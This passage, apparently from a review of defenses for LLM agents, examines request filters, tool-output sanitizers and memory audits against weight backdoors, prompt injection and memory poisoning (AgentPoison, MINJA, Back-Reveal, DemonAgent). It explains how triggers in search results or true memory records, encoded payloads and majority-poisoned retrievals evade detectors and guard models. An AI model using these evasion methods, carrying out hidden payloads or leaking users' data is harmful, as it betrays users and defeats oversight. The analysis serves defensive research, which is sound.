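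Zhang and colleagues chose five triggers with little connection to any task. Two were symbols, "@_@" and ":)", and three were stilted phrases such as "with perspicacious discernment", which a spell-checker would accept. All five worked at least 99.75% of the time on GPT-4o. The phrases would probably also be harder for ONION to catch than a single odd word, because deleting "discernment" alone leaves "with perspicacious", which is no more fluent.

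Even here, paraphrasing the request gave only partial protection. Across 13 models, it lowered the average attack success rate from 42% to 29%, but that average includes weak models that seldom carried out the attack even without paraphrasing. The rate fell from 100% to 85% on GPT-4o and from 96% to 63% on GPT-4o mini. Zhang and colleagues explain that a paraphrase changes the trigger's form but not its meaning, so the agent can still recognize it. A rewrite might turn "with perspicacious discernment" into "with keen judgment", which a capable model can easily match to the phrase in the planted examples.

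Paraphrasing did little harm to ordinary performance. When the trigger was absent, the backdoored agents completed an average of 32% of their tasks without paraphrasing and 34% with it. The effect varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completion rate fell from 91% to 83%, while GPT-4o's rose from 78% to 88%.

The benchmark's other defense against this backdoor shuffles the steps of the example plans in the system prompt and leaves the request unchanged. With this defense, the average ASR rose from 42% to 44%. The rate fell from 96% to 40% on GPT-4o mini but rose from 18% to 94% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so testing only one of these models would have been misleading about the other.

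### A language model as a screen

A third kind of filter asks a language model whether a request looks suspicious. It can use the meaning of the whole request, which perplexity captures poorly. It works well against direct prompt injection, where the attacker's text in the request is a command. *ChannelGuard* (2026) reports that no direct injection got past a language-model classifier in tests with 30 attempts on each of three models. When the attacker reworded the commands, 43% of the injections succeeded against GPT-5 and none succeeded against the other two models.

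A filter on the user's request has much less evidence to use when the backdoor trigger is not a command. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge requests containing triggers for several chatbot backdoors. It flagged nearly all requests with crudely inserted triggers and 40% to 70% of those with better-hidden ones. In the hardest case, where the phrase "fast food" triggered a recommendation of McDonald's, GPT-4 flagged only 5% to 8% of the requests.

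This last test favored the attacker, because a language model had already discarded the triggered requests that sounded unnatural. But any real attacker could do the same with a commercial model.

Making the filter more sensitive to triggers causes false alarms. One version of the defense in *Critical-CoT* (2026) uses instructions and examples in the system prompt to make the model look for triggers in each request. The model flagged the harmless phrase "For Christmas" and produced extra output about an attack that didn't exist. A shopping agent would see that phrase often in December. The instructions and examples also lengthen every request.

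### Testing the request on the model itself

The filters described so far examine the wording of a request. BEAT, a defense introduced in *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), instead tests how the request affects the suspect model. It targets backdoors that make a chatbot obey harmful requests containing the trigger, despite its safety training.

The defender picks a harmful question, the probe $p$, which the model reliably refuses. BEAT samples several answers to the probe alone, then several answers to the probe with the user's request $x$ attached. It flags the request if the two sets of answers differ by more than a threshold $\epsilon$:

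$$\mathcal{D}\big(M(\cdot\mid p),\ M(\cdot\mid p+x)\big) > \epsilon$$

Here $M(\cdot\mid p)$ is the model's distribution of answers to $p$, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far apart the answers are in meaning. The first ten or so words of each answer are enough, because a refusal is clear from the start. The model still refuses if the request is ordinary, but starts to comply if it contains the trigger.

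BEAT had an average AUROC above 99.6% across eight attacks and three models. It doesn't need the trigger to look odd, so in principle a word like "sneakers" would be no harder to detect than "cf". But whether it works depends on the payload. A shopping backdoor that favors Adidas doesn't change what the model refuses, so the probe would get the same answer with or without the trigger. Yi and colleagues say the probe has to be a harmful question because the trigger hardly changes how the model answers harmless ones. To adapt the method to the shopping agent, a defender would need a probe that reveals brand bias, and so would have to guess the payload in advance.

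### A perfect filter, with the trigger in a search result

Suppose a filter solved all these problems, recognizing every trigger in a request and never raising a false alarm. It would stop the backdoor that responds to "sneakers", but it would have to refuse the order or pass it to a different model. It couldn't delete the trigger and let the order continue, because the trigger is the thing the customer wants. It would also stop AgentPoison, because that attack's trigger phrase arrives with the request.

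In Yang and colleagues' Observation-Attack, the trigger is in the search results instead of the user's request. The order for size 10 black sneakers under 170 dollars is harmless, because the backdoor responds only to "Adidas", which the order doesn't mention. The filter correctly passes the order. The agent's search then returns an Adidas pair, which triggers the backdoor, and the agent buys that pair.

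The filter worked correctly in this run. ONION might have deleted a word or two, and a rephrasing step might have changed the request to "black trainers, size 10, under $170", but the search would have returned much the same shoes. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with 50 poisoned trajectories, a perfect request filter would have cut the request trigger's ASR from 100% to 0% but left the observation trigger's at 78%.

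A more accurate request filter can't close this gap. Suppose two customers send the same sentence on different days, and Adidas is out of stock on the second day. The backdoor fires only in the first run, but any filter that reads only the request must give both runs the same score. On such pairs its AUROC is exactly 50%. Li and colleagues note in the ReAgent paper that a backdoor can also respond to a particular file in a directory, so the operating-system agent can face the same problem. A user who asks the agent to tidy that directory types the same words whether or not the file is there.

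## Can cleaning tool outputs remove a trigger from what the agent reads?

No filter on requests can catch the order for black sneakers, because the trigger, "Adidas", appears only after the agent searches. A tool-output sanitizer instead inspects what a tool returns and flags or removes suspicious content before the agent reads it. Current sanitizers remove most prompt injections in standard tests, because an injection contains an instruction that the sanitizer can look for. But a backdoor in the weights needs only a trigger, such as a brand name, which most sanitizers would leave in place.

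### How sanitizers find injected instructions

The least selective sanitizer is a classifier that scores a whole tool output and stops the agent if the score is too high. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested one on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as managing email, banking and booking travel, with instructions injected into some tool outputs. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, no injection succeeded. But even when not under attack, the agent completed only 7% of its tasks, down from 69% without the classifier.

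A more recent test had a milder version of the same problem. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a classifier called PIGuard cut the success rate of standard injections against DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated by the benchmark still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

Das and colleagues' alternative, CommandSans, deletes text that appears to instruct an AI system and lets the agent continue with the rest of the tool output. A language model with 279 million parameters classifies each token as part of such an instruction or not, and the sanitizer removes the tokens that are. It leaves instructions to people in place. In one of their examples, an email contains a request for John to send in his application and, further down, an instruction for an email assistant to forward bank statements. CommandSans is meant to delete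 only the instruction to the assistant. The labeling model is too small to follow instructions itself, so an attacker can't easily hijack the sanitizer with the text it is checking.

The table shows results on AgentDojo for the version of CommandSans whose training included some sample injections.

| Agent's model | ASR, no defense | ASR, CommandSans | Tasks completed without attack, no defense | Tasks completed without attack, CommandSans |
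|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

Das and colleagues also asked experts to break the defense on a simple email agent. Only two methods worked in 360 submissions. One disguised keywords with punctuation, a weakness that retraining fixed. The other, which succeeded once, presented the attacker's demand as a compliance rule instead of an order.

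A defender can also use a full-size language model to clean tool outputs, in which case what gets removed depends on the prompt's wording. In the "Tool-Output Firewall" from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the model must remove injected text that directs the agent to anything unrelated to the user's task. Under the stricter prompt in *CausalArmor* (2026), the model must remove instructions and hidden text, and keep only facts relevant to the user's request.

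*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) sanitizes tool outputs with fixed rules and no model. The rules remove forged chat messages, text that addresses the agent about its task, dictated tool calls, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. The benchmark's standard attack never succeeded across three models and four groups of AgentDojo tasks. However, SPILLWAY also checks where each action sends money or data, so this result doesn't show how well the sanitizer works alone. One of the rules also matches the exact template of the standard attack, which a real attacker has no reason to use.

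### Filters on hidden page elements

Web agents often read a page's code or its accessibility tree (a text outline also used by screen readers), so they may receive text that human visitors can't see. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed about 15,400 injected instructions. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. A filter that passes on only visible text would remove those without analyzing their meaning.

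Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, built such a filter into a browser. It blocks text that is almost transparent, has a font size near zero, or lies suspiciously outside the visible area, and it takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. On its own, it stopped 89 attacks, or 13% of those in the test. The test included 240 attacks that used hidden text, so the filter caught at most 37% of the kind it was designed to stop. It also deliberately leaves alone accessibility labels, which blind users need.

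Some agent software already removes invisible text for practical reasons. The browser agent in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) receives a version of the page without elements that are off-screen, covered or not displayed, because the agent couldn't usefully act on them.

Unlike the other sanitizers, a visibility filter ignores what the text says, so it can remove a backdoor trigger that looks innocent, as long as the attacker has hidden it from view.

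### What remains after the instruction is gone

Boisvert and colleagues' notation makes the difference between an injection and a trigger precise. When an attacker tampers with a web page or tool to mislead a teacher agent, the teacher's observation has three parts:

$$o^{\dagger} = (o,\ \tau,\ j)$$

Here $o$ is the ordinary content, $\tau$ is the trigger and $j$ is the injected instruction. Suppose a sanitizer $g$ removes every instruction and nothing else. Then

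$$g(o,\ \tau,\ j) = (o,\ \tau)$$

A model without the backdoor that reads the cleaned text $(o, \tau)$ does the user's task, but a backdoored model carries out the payload, because $\tau$ alone is enough to trigger it. Since the danger depends on which model reads the text, a sanitizer that examines only the text cannot determine whether it is safe.

In the shopping example, the search returns a pair of Adidas shoes for 110 dollars. CommandSans would find no instruction to delete. A language model told to keep only relevant facts would keep the brand, since brand matters to shoe buyers. A defender could strip brand names from all search results, but the agent would then shop poorly, and an attacker might use a different trigger, such as color, in the next backdoor.

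Das and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on the model's training, so their tool, CommandSans, was not designed to remove backdoor triggers. Its scope is also narrow. When attackers in one test injected malicious code together with an instruction to use it, CommandSans removed the instruction but left the code, and the attack success rate stayed at about 35%.

Cleaning is more likely to remove a trigger that has nothing to do with the task. The *CausalArmor* prompt might remove a privacy notice or a page footer as irrelevant, even if it contained no instruction. The Tool-Output Firewall's prompt would probably keep both. This is a guess from the wording of the prompts, but it suggests that a defender worried about backdoors is better off testing whether text is relevant to the task than whether it is hostile.

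Some triggered attacks do contain an instruction that a defense can detect. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions in retrieved documents that tell an unmodified agent to wait for a condition, such as the user saying "thanks", and then act. The trigger comes in a later request, but the conditional instruction is already in the tool output. Existing classifiers missed many of these instructions. A small classifier trained on similar examples cut the attack success rate from about a third to 3%, with a cutoff set to flag 5% of harmless documents. A classifier can learn to recognize wording like "when the user says thanks, do this", but it can learn that a word like "Adidas" is suspicious only if the defender already knows the trigger.

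*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that keeps all the text in each tool output but converts it to an image. Models can read the image but are less likely to follow instructions in it. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 mini fell from 29% to 8%. The study didn't test backdoors. An agent could still read the word "Adidas" in an image of search results, so a backdoor triggered by that word might well fire. It might also fail if training had linked the payload only to the word as text.

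### The tests in *Malice in Agentland*

Boisvert and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on triggers in tool outputs. They tested each of their three planting methods on τ-Bench and WebArena. In nearly all the tests, the payload was to leak either the customer's details or the user's goal to the attacker's server.

In the direct-poisoning test, the attacker added bad examples to the training data. The τ-Bench trigger was an official-sounding privacy notice in a customer's record, and the WebArena trigger was a passage about website accessibility in a hidden page element. Neither trigger contained instructions for the agent. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with 100 poisoned τ-Bench samples, 2.5% of the training data, leaked data in 97% of triggered runs. With 40 poisoned samples, it never leaked data. On WebArena, 454 poisoned samples, 1% of the training data, led to an attack success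 rate of 99%.

In the second test, a developer took a model that already had the backdoor and trained it further on clean data. After thousands of clean samples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. In a related experiment, reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks raised a poisoned agent's task success from 35% to about 45% but left its attack success rate at almost 100%. The reward didn't discourage leaks because the agent could leak information and still complete the task.

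In the third test, the attacker injected instructions into the environment. The teacher agent followed some of them, which put 200 bad samples among 4,000 for τ-Bench and 1,242 among about 54,000 for the web. The web samples had passed two rounds of checks by another language model, which labeled each recording with a goal and discarded those that made little sense. Student agents trained on the recordings then leaked data in more than 90% of runs when the same injection appeared.

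Boisvert and colleagues summarize their results by saying that agents leaked confidential user data in over 80% of cases, but the rate was lower in some settings. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, a model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in only 47% of runs, compared with almost 100% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

With 5% of the web data poisoned, a natural-sounding trigger of 100 tokens worked 98% of the time, and a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked 8% of the time. This is a problem for sanitizers that look for strange text, because the strangest triggers were the hardest to plant.

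Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a developer could have screened out the poisoned samples before training by running four guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, over them. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples the model caught, then its false-positive rate.

| Guard model | Web, trigger only | Web, injected instruction | τ-Bench, trigger only | τ-Bench, injected instruction |
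|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 69.3% / 0% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

With only a trigger present, no guard model detected more than 8% of the poisoned samples, even though the samples also contained the malicious action. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest detection rate, but it flagged harmless web samples slightly more often than poisoned ones. On τ-Bench it flagged half the harmless data, because it reacts to any personal data and customer-service conversations contain many addresses and card numbers.

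Guard models did little better during the agents' actual runs. LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian stopped none of the τ-Bench leaks. On the web, with only the trigger present, they lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 94% and 95%. LlamaFirewall's false-positive rate on τ-Bench was low, at most about 3%.

These guard models flag content but don't delete it, and Boisvert and colleagues didn't test any sanitizer that rewrites observations. A filter that strips hidden text would probably have removed their web trigger, which was in a hidden element. But an attacker who expected such a filter could make the same passage about accessibility visible, and it would look like ordinary website text. The privacy notice in the customer's record was already ordinary text, so this filter probably wouldn't have removed it.

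### Cleaning during trace collection and at deployment

A sanitizer is most likely to stop environment poisoning while the teacher is recording examples. The teacher has no backdoor yet, so the attacker needs an instruction to make it misbehave. If the sanitizer removes that instruction before the teacher reads it, the teacher does the task properly and the recording is clean.

The guard models' results offer some support for this. AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned web samples when an injected instruction was present and 3% when only a trigger was, although the two sets of samples also differed in other ways. On τ-Bench, it caught only 10% even with the instruction present. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none in either setting, and Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the injected text hijacked the guard models. Das and colleagues hoped to avoid this danger by using a model too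 small to follow instructions.

Removing only some of the poisoned samples may not prevent a backdoor, since it needs so few. AprielGuard would leave more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples in the training data. In the direct-poisoning tests, the web backdoor worked occasionally with 225 samples and almost always with 454, so the outcome with 370 is hard to predict. On τ-Bench, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned samples, when 100 had been more than enough for the backdoor to work.

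It also matters whether the developer cleans the tool outputs before or after the teacher acts on them. Suppose the teacher has already obeyed the injection and taken the malicious action $a^{\dagger}$, and the developer then runs a sanitizer over the finished recordings. The sanitizer deletes $j$ but leaves the action:

$$(o,\ \tau,\ j) \rightarrow a^{\dagger} \quad \text{becomes} \quad (o,\ \tau) \rightarrow a^{\dagger}$$

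Removing an injection from a finished recording leaves an innocent-looking observation followed by a malicious action, which is the kind of sample an attacker would contribute in direct poisoning. Cleaning at this stage could therefore make things worse by teaching the student to respond to the trigger alone. It is safer to discard the whole recording.

A teacher that resists injections would also help. Boisvert and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, as their web teacher. When Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed set of injections on newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 followed none of them on AgentDojo and GPT-5.5 followed 0.8%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 83%. A low score on fixed injections is weak evidence that a model resists attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 1.5% of them, but its worst-case attack success rate on banking tasks was 98% once attackers had adapted their injections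 to the model.

If the student has learned to respond to the trigger alone, the attacker no longer needs the instruction at deployment. Boisvert and colleagues showed this for direct poisoning. For environment poisoning, they also used the full injection as the trigger at deployment, so a good sanitizer might have removed it then too. Their results don't show whether a student trained on recordings with both a trigger and an instruction would respond to the trigger alone. If it had mainly learned to obey that kind of instruction, cleaning tool outputs at deployment would still protect it.

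### Back-Reveal and disguised retrieval calls

Retrieval filters also inspect what tools return. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tested these filters against Back-Reveal, a backdoor in the model's weights. Its trigger is one to five ordinary keywords from some field, such as the names of streaming programs. The trigger first appears in the user's request, such as when someone asks for help with a livestream. The agent then looks up what it has stored about the user and sends that information to the attacker's server in a call that looks like a document search.

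The backdoor fired on at least 94% of triggered requests on all three open models, which had 7 to 20 billion parameters. With two or more keywords, it fired on at most 0.3% of unrelated requests.

The trigger can later appear in tool output, because the attacker's server answers the fake search with a document that may contain the same keywords. When the agent reads or repeats them, the backdoor can fire again, even if the user's next message doesn't mention streaming. A sanitizer would then have access to the trigger, but these keywords are normal in a document about streaming.

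Zhang and Pei tested whether three kinds of retrieval filter would block the attacker's document. Rerankers score documents by relevance to the question and keep the best few. NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard are software packages that screen text for injections and other unwanted content. The table shows how often the document got through reranking alone (first column) and reranking combined with each package (other two columns).

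| Attacker's document | Reranker | Reranker and NeMo Guardrails | Reranker and LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| With an open request for personal details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| With an indirect hint | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The filters did fairly well against open requests, which are instructions, but they let through most of the hints, which were worded as plain facts. One hint, for example, stated that network speed varies by internet provider and region. A backdoored agent could take that sentence as a cue to ask the user for their provider and region.

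Even the 27% overstates how well these filters prevent the leak itself, because they inspect the document that the attacker's server returns, after the search request has already sent out the user's data. Blocking every such document would stop the attacker from steering the rest of the conversation, but it wouldn't prevent the first leak. Zhang and Pei conclude that defenders need to check the agent's outgoing tool calls as well as the text that comes back.

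## What does an audit of the agent's memory find?

Agents save some of what they read, so text that gets past a tool-output sanitizer can return to the context weeks later. A memory audit checks the saved records. The best-known audit removes most planted records when they are a minority of what the agent retrieves, though in one outside test it also flagged nearly half of the legitimate records. An audit of record contents can't find a backdoor in the model's weights, because the record that triggers it may be true and harmless.

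### How memory works and where to audit it

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes short-term memory, which holds the agent's reasoning and actions during the current task, from long-term memory, which keeps records of past tasks. A typical long-term record pairs a user's request with what the agent did.

To find useful records, many agents use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Let $E(q)$ be the list for a new request and $E(k)$ the list for a stored one. The agent computes their cosine similarity,

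$$\text{sim}(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

and copies the $K$ records with the highest scores into its context. An order for black sneakers might score 0.9 against an old order for white sneakers and 0.3 against one for a desk lamp, so the agent would see the sneaker order.

Newer memory systems also rewrite what they save. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five of them in *MemoryDojo*, injecting one instruction into one tool output and following it through later tasks. Four systems saved the instruction in some form in at least about 98% of runs, while Mem0, which extracts short facts, saved it in 61%. Retrieval varied more. A-MEM, which keeps linked notes, returned the instruction in 90% of later tasks, while Graphiti, which builds a graph of facts, returned it in 33%. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the instruction word for word,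 but the facts it returned did not include the instruction.

A defender can audit memory when the agent writes a record, while the record is in the store, or when the agent retrieves it. A check at write time keeps a bad record out altogether and can be very fast. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that its check takes about 2 milliseconds per write. But as *MemPoison* (2026) points out, such a check can use only the new record, its source and the current contents of memory. It can't account for fragments that arrive later or the task that will eventually trigger the payload.

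An audit of the whole store can compare records that arrived at different times, though it still has no request to compare them with. It also has to find copies, because an agent that retrieves a planted instruction and follows it may save the result as a new record. In the MemoryDojo tests, when A-MEM returned poisoned content, it included at least one such copy about 40% of the time, and 63% of the time after the researchers tuned the injected text. Deleting only the original record would have left those copies in place.

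An audit at retrieval time gives the defender the most evidence, because the defender can examine the request together with the records retrieved for it. However, the defender has to repeat the audit for every request, and each audit takes more work as the number of retrieved records grows.

### AgentPoison: trigger in the request, payload in the record

In one test in AgentPoison (2024), Chen and colleagues added 20 malicious cases to the roughly 23,000 in a driving agent's memory. Each malicious case pairs an ordinary driving situation and a trigger phrase with a sudden stop. The request matters because the agent retrieves these cases when the phrase appears in it.

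A filter on the request finds an odd phrase but no harmful instruction. In tests on the driving agent and a question-answering agent, the attack still achieved its final effect in 47% to 62% of runs after a perplexity filter or rephrasing. An auditor who reads one of the planted records finds a past case where the car stopped suddenly, which is sometimes the right thing to do. The record also contains the trigger phrase, since retrieval depends on it, but nothing marks the phrase as a trigger. The pattern becomes clear only to someone who sees the request and the records together and notices that a phrase unrelated to the traffic retrieves several cases that all recommend stopping.

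An audit of the whole store might also detect planted records by how they cluster in the embedding space. Chen and colleagues choose the trigger phrase so that requests containing it form a tight group, far from ordinary requests, and the planted records should form a similar group. A single planted record would not form a group, though, and the attack still had an average retrieval success rate of 62% with only one.

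### MINJA: the agent writes the bad record itself

AgentPoison requires some way to add records to the store, but MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, needs only an ordinary user account. The attacker sends the agent a series of misleading requests, and the agent saves its own answers to them. In a medical example, the agent saves a record that pairs a normal question about patient A with reasoning that looks up patient B. When someone later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves this record, imitates it, and may return patient B's prescription.

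The trigger here is the patient's ID, which the victim has to type. Dong and colleagues tested shopping, medical-records and question-answering agents. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the agent followed the malicious reasoning in 76.8% of attacks.

Checking where the records came from would find nothing wrong, because the agent wrote them in the normal way. Cryptographic signatures have the same weakness. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that a signature proves that an authorized component wrote a record, but not that the record is true.

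MINJA assumes that all users share one memory. Giving each user a separate store would stop the basic attack, although an attacker could still hijack the victim's account. Separate stores would also deprive the agent of other users' experience, which is why developers share memory.

### How A-MemGuard compares records

A memory record that is harmful only in combination with a certain request is hard to judge on its own. In Agent Security Bench, a detector based on a language model missed 66% of poisoned memory entries. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025; ICML 2026) therefore audits records when the agent retrieves them and compares them with one another.

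Suppose a customer asks for black sneakers and the agent retrieves four old orders. For each order, A-MemGuard has the agent's model work out how it would handle the new request with only that order as a guide. It then reduces each answer to a chain of linked items. Three chains might run from "sneakers" to "matching pairs" to "best price", while the fourth runs straight from "sneakers" to "Adidas".

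A language model acting as judge then writes a consensus plan from all four chains and decides whether each chain agrees with it. In the paper's notation, $\hat\rho_i$ is the chain from record $m_i$, $\hat P$ is the full set of chains, and $S_{\text{div}}$ measures how far a chain departs from the rest. The agent keeps the records

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{val}}=\{\,m_i : S_{\text{div}}(\hat\rho_i,\hat P)\le\tau\,\}$$

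where $\tau$ is a cutoff. In the main version, the judge's yes or no replaces the score and the cutoff. A-MemGuard drops the Adidas order and saves its chain in a separate store of "lessons". Before the agent acts, it compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one of them. The lessons are meant to stop a bad decision from becoming a precedent for the next one.

The table shows results for A-MemGuard against AgentPoison on a health-records agent and a question-answering agent. DPR and REALM are two retrieval methods. Each cell gives the figure without a defense, then with A-MemGuard. The attack success rate (ASR) is for the complete attack, and accuracy is for ordinary tasks.

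| Model and retrieval method | Health records, ASR | Health records, accuracy | Questions, ASR | Questions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, DPR | 100% → 36% | 83% → 71% | 36% → 23% | 63% → 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | 100% → 36% | 63% → 64% | 48% → 43% | 52% → 66% |
| GPT-4o mini, REALM | 100% → 13% | 77% → 75% | 28% → 18% | 71% → 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | 100% → 6% | 49% → 39% | 54% → 34% | 60% → 54% |

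According to the paper's abstract, A-MemGuard cuts attack success rates by over 95%. That figure matches the results for the retrieval stage on the health-records agent, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. For the complete attack, the rate fell by 64% to 94% on that agent and by 11% to 36% on the question-answering agent.

The attack may not have caused some of the remaining "successes". With Llama and DPR, no poisoned record got through on the question-answering task, yet the ASR was 43%. This agent often answered wrongly even without an attack, and some of its wrong answers probably matched the one the attacker wanted.

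A-MemGuard lowered the success rate of a MINJA-type attack from 67% to 26% on GPT-4o mini and from 66% to 23% on Llama. A language model that audited the retrieved text without comparing reasoning chains lowered the rate only to 57% and 60%. Comparing the chains roughly doubled the health-records agent's token use, from about 3,600 to 7,800.

Changes in accuracy on ordinary tasks ranged from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 14. Wei and colleagues describe the loss in ordinary performance as minimal. *MAFIA* (2026) reports a later test of the official A-MemGuard code with GPT-5.4 mini on medical records, against an attack designed for audited agents. A-MemGuard flagged 72% to 81% of the poisoned records that the agent retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the benign ones. At that rate, an agent that retrieves four benign records per request would lose almost two of them on average.

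A simplified version did better in *SMSR* (2026), where only 3.8% of attacks succeeded in 450 trials. This version compares the agent's answers with and without memory, and uses the one without memory if they differ. The questions were about one company's internal policies, which the model couldn't know without memory, so the check always flagged the malicious answer. It would probably have flagged many legitimate answers for the same reason.

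### When most of the retrieved records are poisoned

Wei and colleagues assume that memory consists mainly of benign records, but the check depends on the few records the agent retrieves for one request. If three of the four old orders favor Adidas, the consensus plan is to buy Adidas, and A-MemGuard drops the one benign order. It would then save the reasoning from that order as a lesson in what to avoid, which could leave the agent worse off than with no defense.

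An attacker can get this majority without filling the whole store, because AgentPoison's trigger phrase is designed to pull the planted records to the top of the results. For their 82% figure, Chen and colleagues counted retrieval as successful only when every retrieved record was poisoned. They argue that defenses that examine each retrieved text separately and then combine the results can do little in that situation.

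A-MemGuard's good results on the health-records agent would be hard to explain if all the retrieved records had been poisoned, because there would have been no majority of clean records to outweigh them. But Chen and colleagues planted only two records in that agent's memory. If Wei and colleagues did the same, at most half of the four records the agent retrieved could have been malicious.

Their test of different retrieval sizes fits this explanation. The complete attack succeeded 42% of the time when the agent retrieved two records, 36% with four, and 4% with eight. Retrieving more records is therefore a simple way to strengthen the check, but the attacker can respond by planting more. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records and fails against one that floods the store with forgeries that agree with one another.

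The consensus check also needs at least two retrieved records to compare. When the agent retrieves only one, the adaptation of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check.

### DemonAgent and the 0% detection rate

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *DemonAgent* that a memory audit never detected their attack, which succeeded every time in their tests. It succeeded far less often in Feng and colleagues' tests. The 0% detection rate depends a good deal on how the audit worked.

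The audit covered only the agent's short-term memory, which is the record of a single run. After each task, GPT-4o read this record and the result, looking for suspicious code or symbols that seemed out of place. Human reviewers then rechecked the runs GPT-4o had flagged, but not the ones it had passed, so they could correct its false alarms but not its misses. GPT-4o was also told in its instructions that the material had "no issues in execution logic", which ruled out one thing an auditor might have questioned.

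The attack code was in the agent's tools. When the agent called a poisoned tool, the tool left an encoded string in memory. The decoding key was elsewhere and disappeared after the run, so the auditor saw only a meaningless string. When Zhu and colleagues left the code unencoded, the same audit caught it 100% of the time. It also caught some of the attacks that used base64, a common encoding.

The result shows that an audit that looks for recognizable code can miss disguised code. It is weaker evidence about memory audits in general. The attacker controlled the components that decoded and ran the payload, along with many of the tools, including 20 of 22 in the banking tests of the simpler version. A defender who inspected the tools' code could have read the payload. Zhu and colleagues also didn't measure a false-positive rate, so it is unclear how often this auditor would have flagged a clean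 run.

### Watching for a recall before an email

A defender can also monitor how the agent uses its memory records instead of inspecting their contents. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (earlier titled *Forensic Trajectory Signatures*), Leong (2026) tried this for attacks that plant an instruction in memory to email information to the attacker. The detector reads only the log of tool calls. In its simplest form, it flags any session in which the agent recalled a stored fact before sending an email.

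On 2,520 runs, the rule had an AUROC of 95.6%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 99.0% using 19 features of the log. But all of these runs came from an agent whose memory the attacker had poisoned, so the figures measure how well the detectors separate successful attacks from failed ones. The random forest's higher score also means little, because the runs contained only 22 distinct combinations of features and a lookup table of those combinations did equally well.

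Ordinary agents also look things up before they write emails. In tests on 13 models, the rule flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. Even at the lowest of these rates, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real if one session in 100 were an attack. Leong has withdrawn the recommendation to use the rule as a detector. A combined test that also checked the email's recipient still flagged 45% of legitimate external business emails.

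The rule also requires that retrieval appear in the log as a tool call. When the agent could get the attacker's address only through a logged recall, the recall came first in all 289 successful attacks. Many agents don't retrieve records this way. In the design that MINJA exploits, the surrounding software finds similar records and adds them to the context before the model starts, so the agent doesn't need to call a memory tool. In Leong's version of MINJA, the log showed the agent reading the poisoned record in all 80 successful attacks where it had to fetch the record with a memory tool, but in none of the 141 where the software supplied the record, even though the agent still had a memory tool. These runs covered only a few distinct scenarios.

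Developers can fix this blind spot by logging the software's own retrievals, which standard monitoring tools already support. The log would show which record preceded an action, but the defender would still need to decide whether the record was malicious.

### When the record is true and the model is backdoored

A true note about returned Adidas shoes in the shopping agent's memory can trigger a backdoor in the agent's weights without anyone tampering with the memory. An audit of the note when it is written would find an accurate fact from a real order, and an audit of the whole memory would find it among many similar notes about returns. The note would also pass signature checks, source checks and searches for hidden instructions. Those results would be correct, because a clean model could read the note safely and even use it to avoid a brand the customer disliked.

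A-MemGuard is a partial exception, since it tests what the agent's own model does with each record. A backdoored model that reads the Adidas note might produce a reasoning chain that leads straight to an Adidas pair, while the other records lead to a price comparison. The judge could then drop the note. Wei and colleagues tested only planted records, so this is a guess. The method would fail if most of the retrieved notes mentioned the brand, or if the payload appeared in the agent's actions but not in its reasoning.

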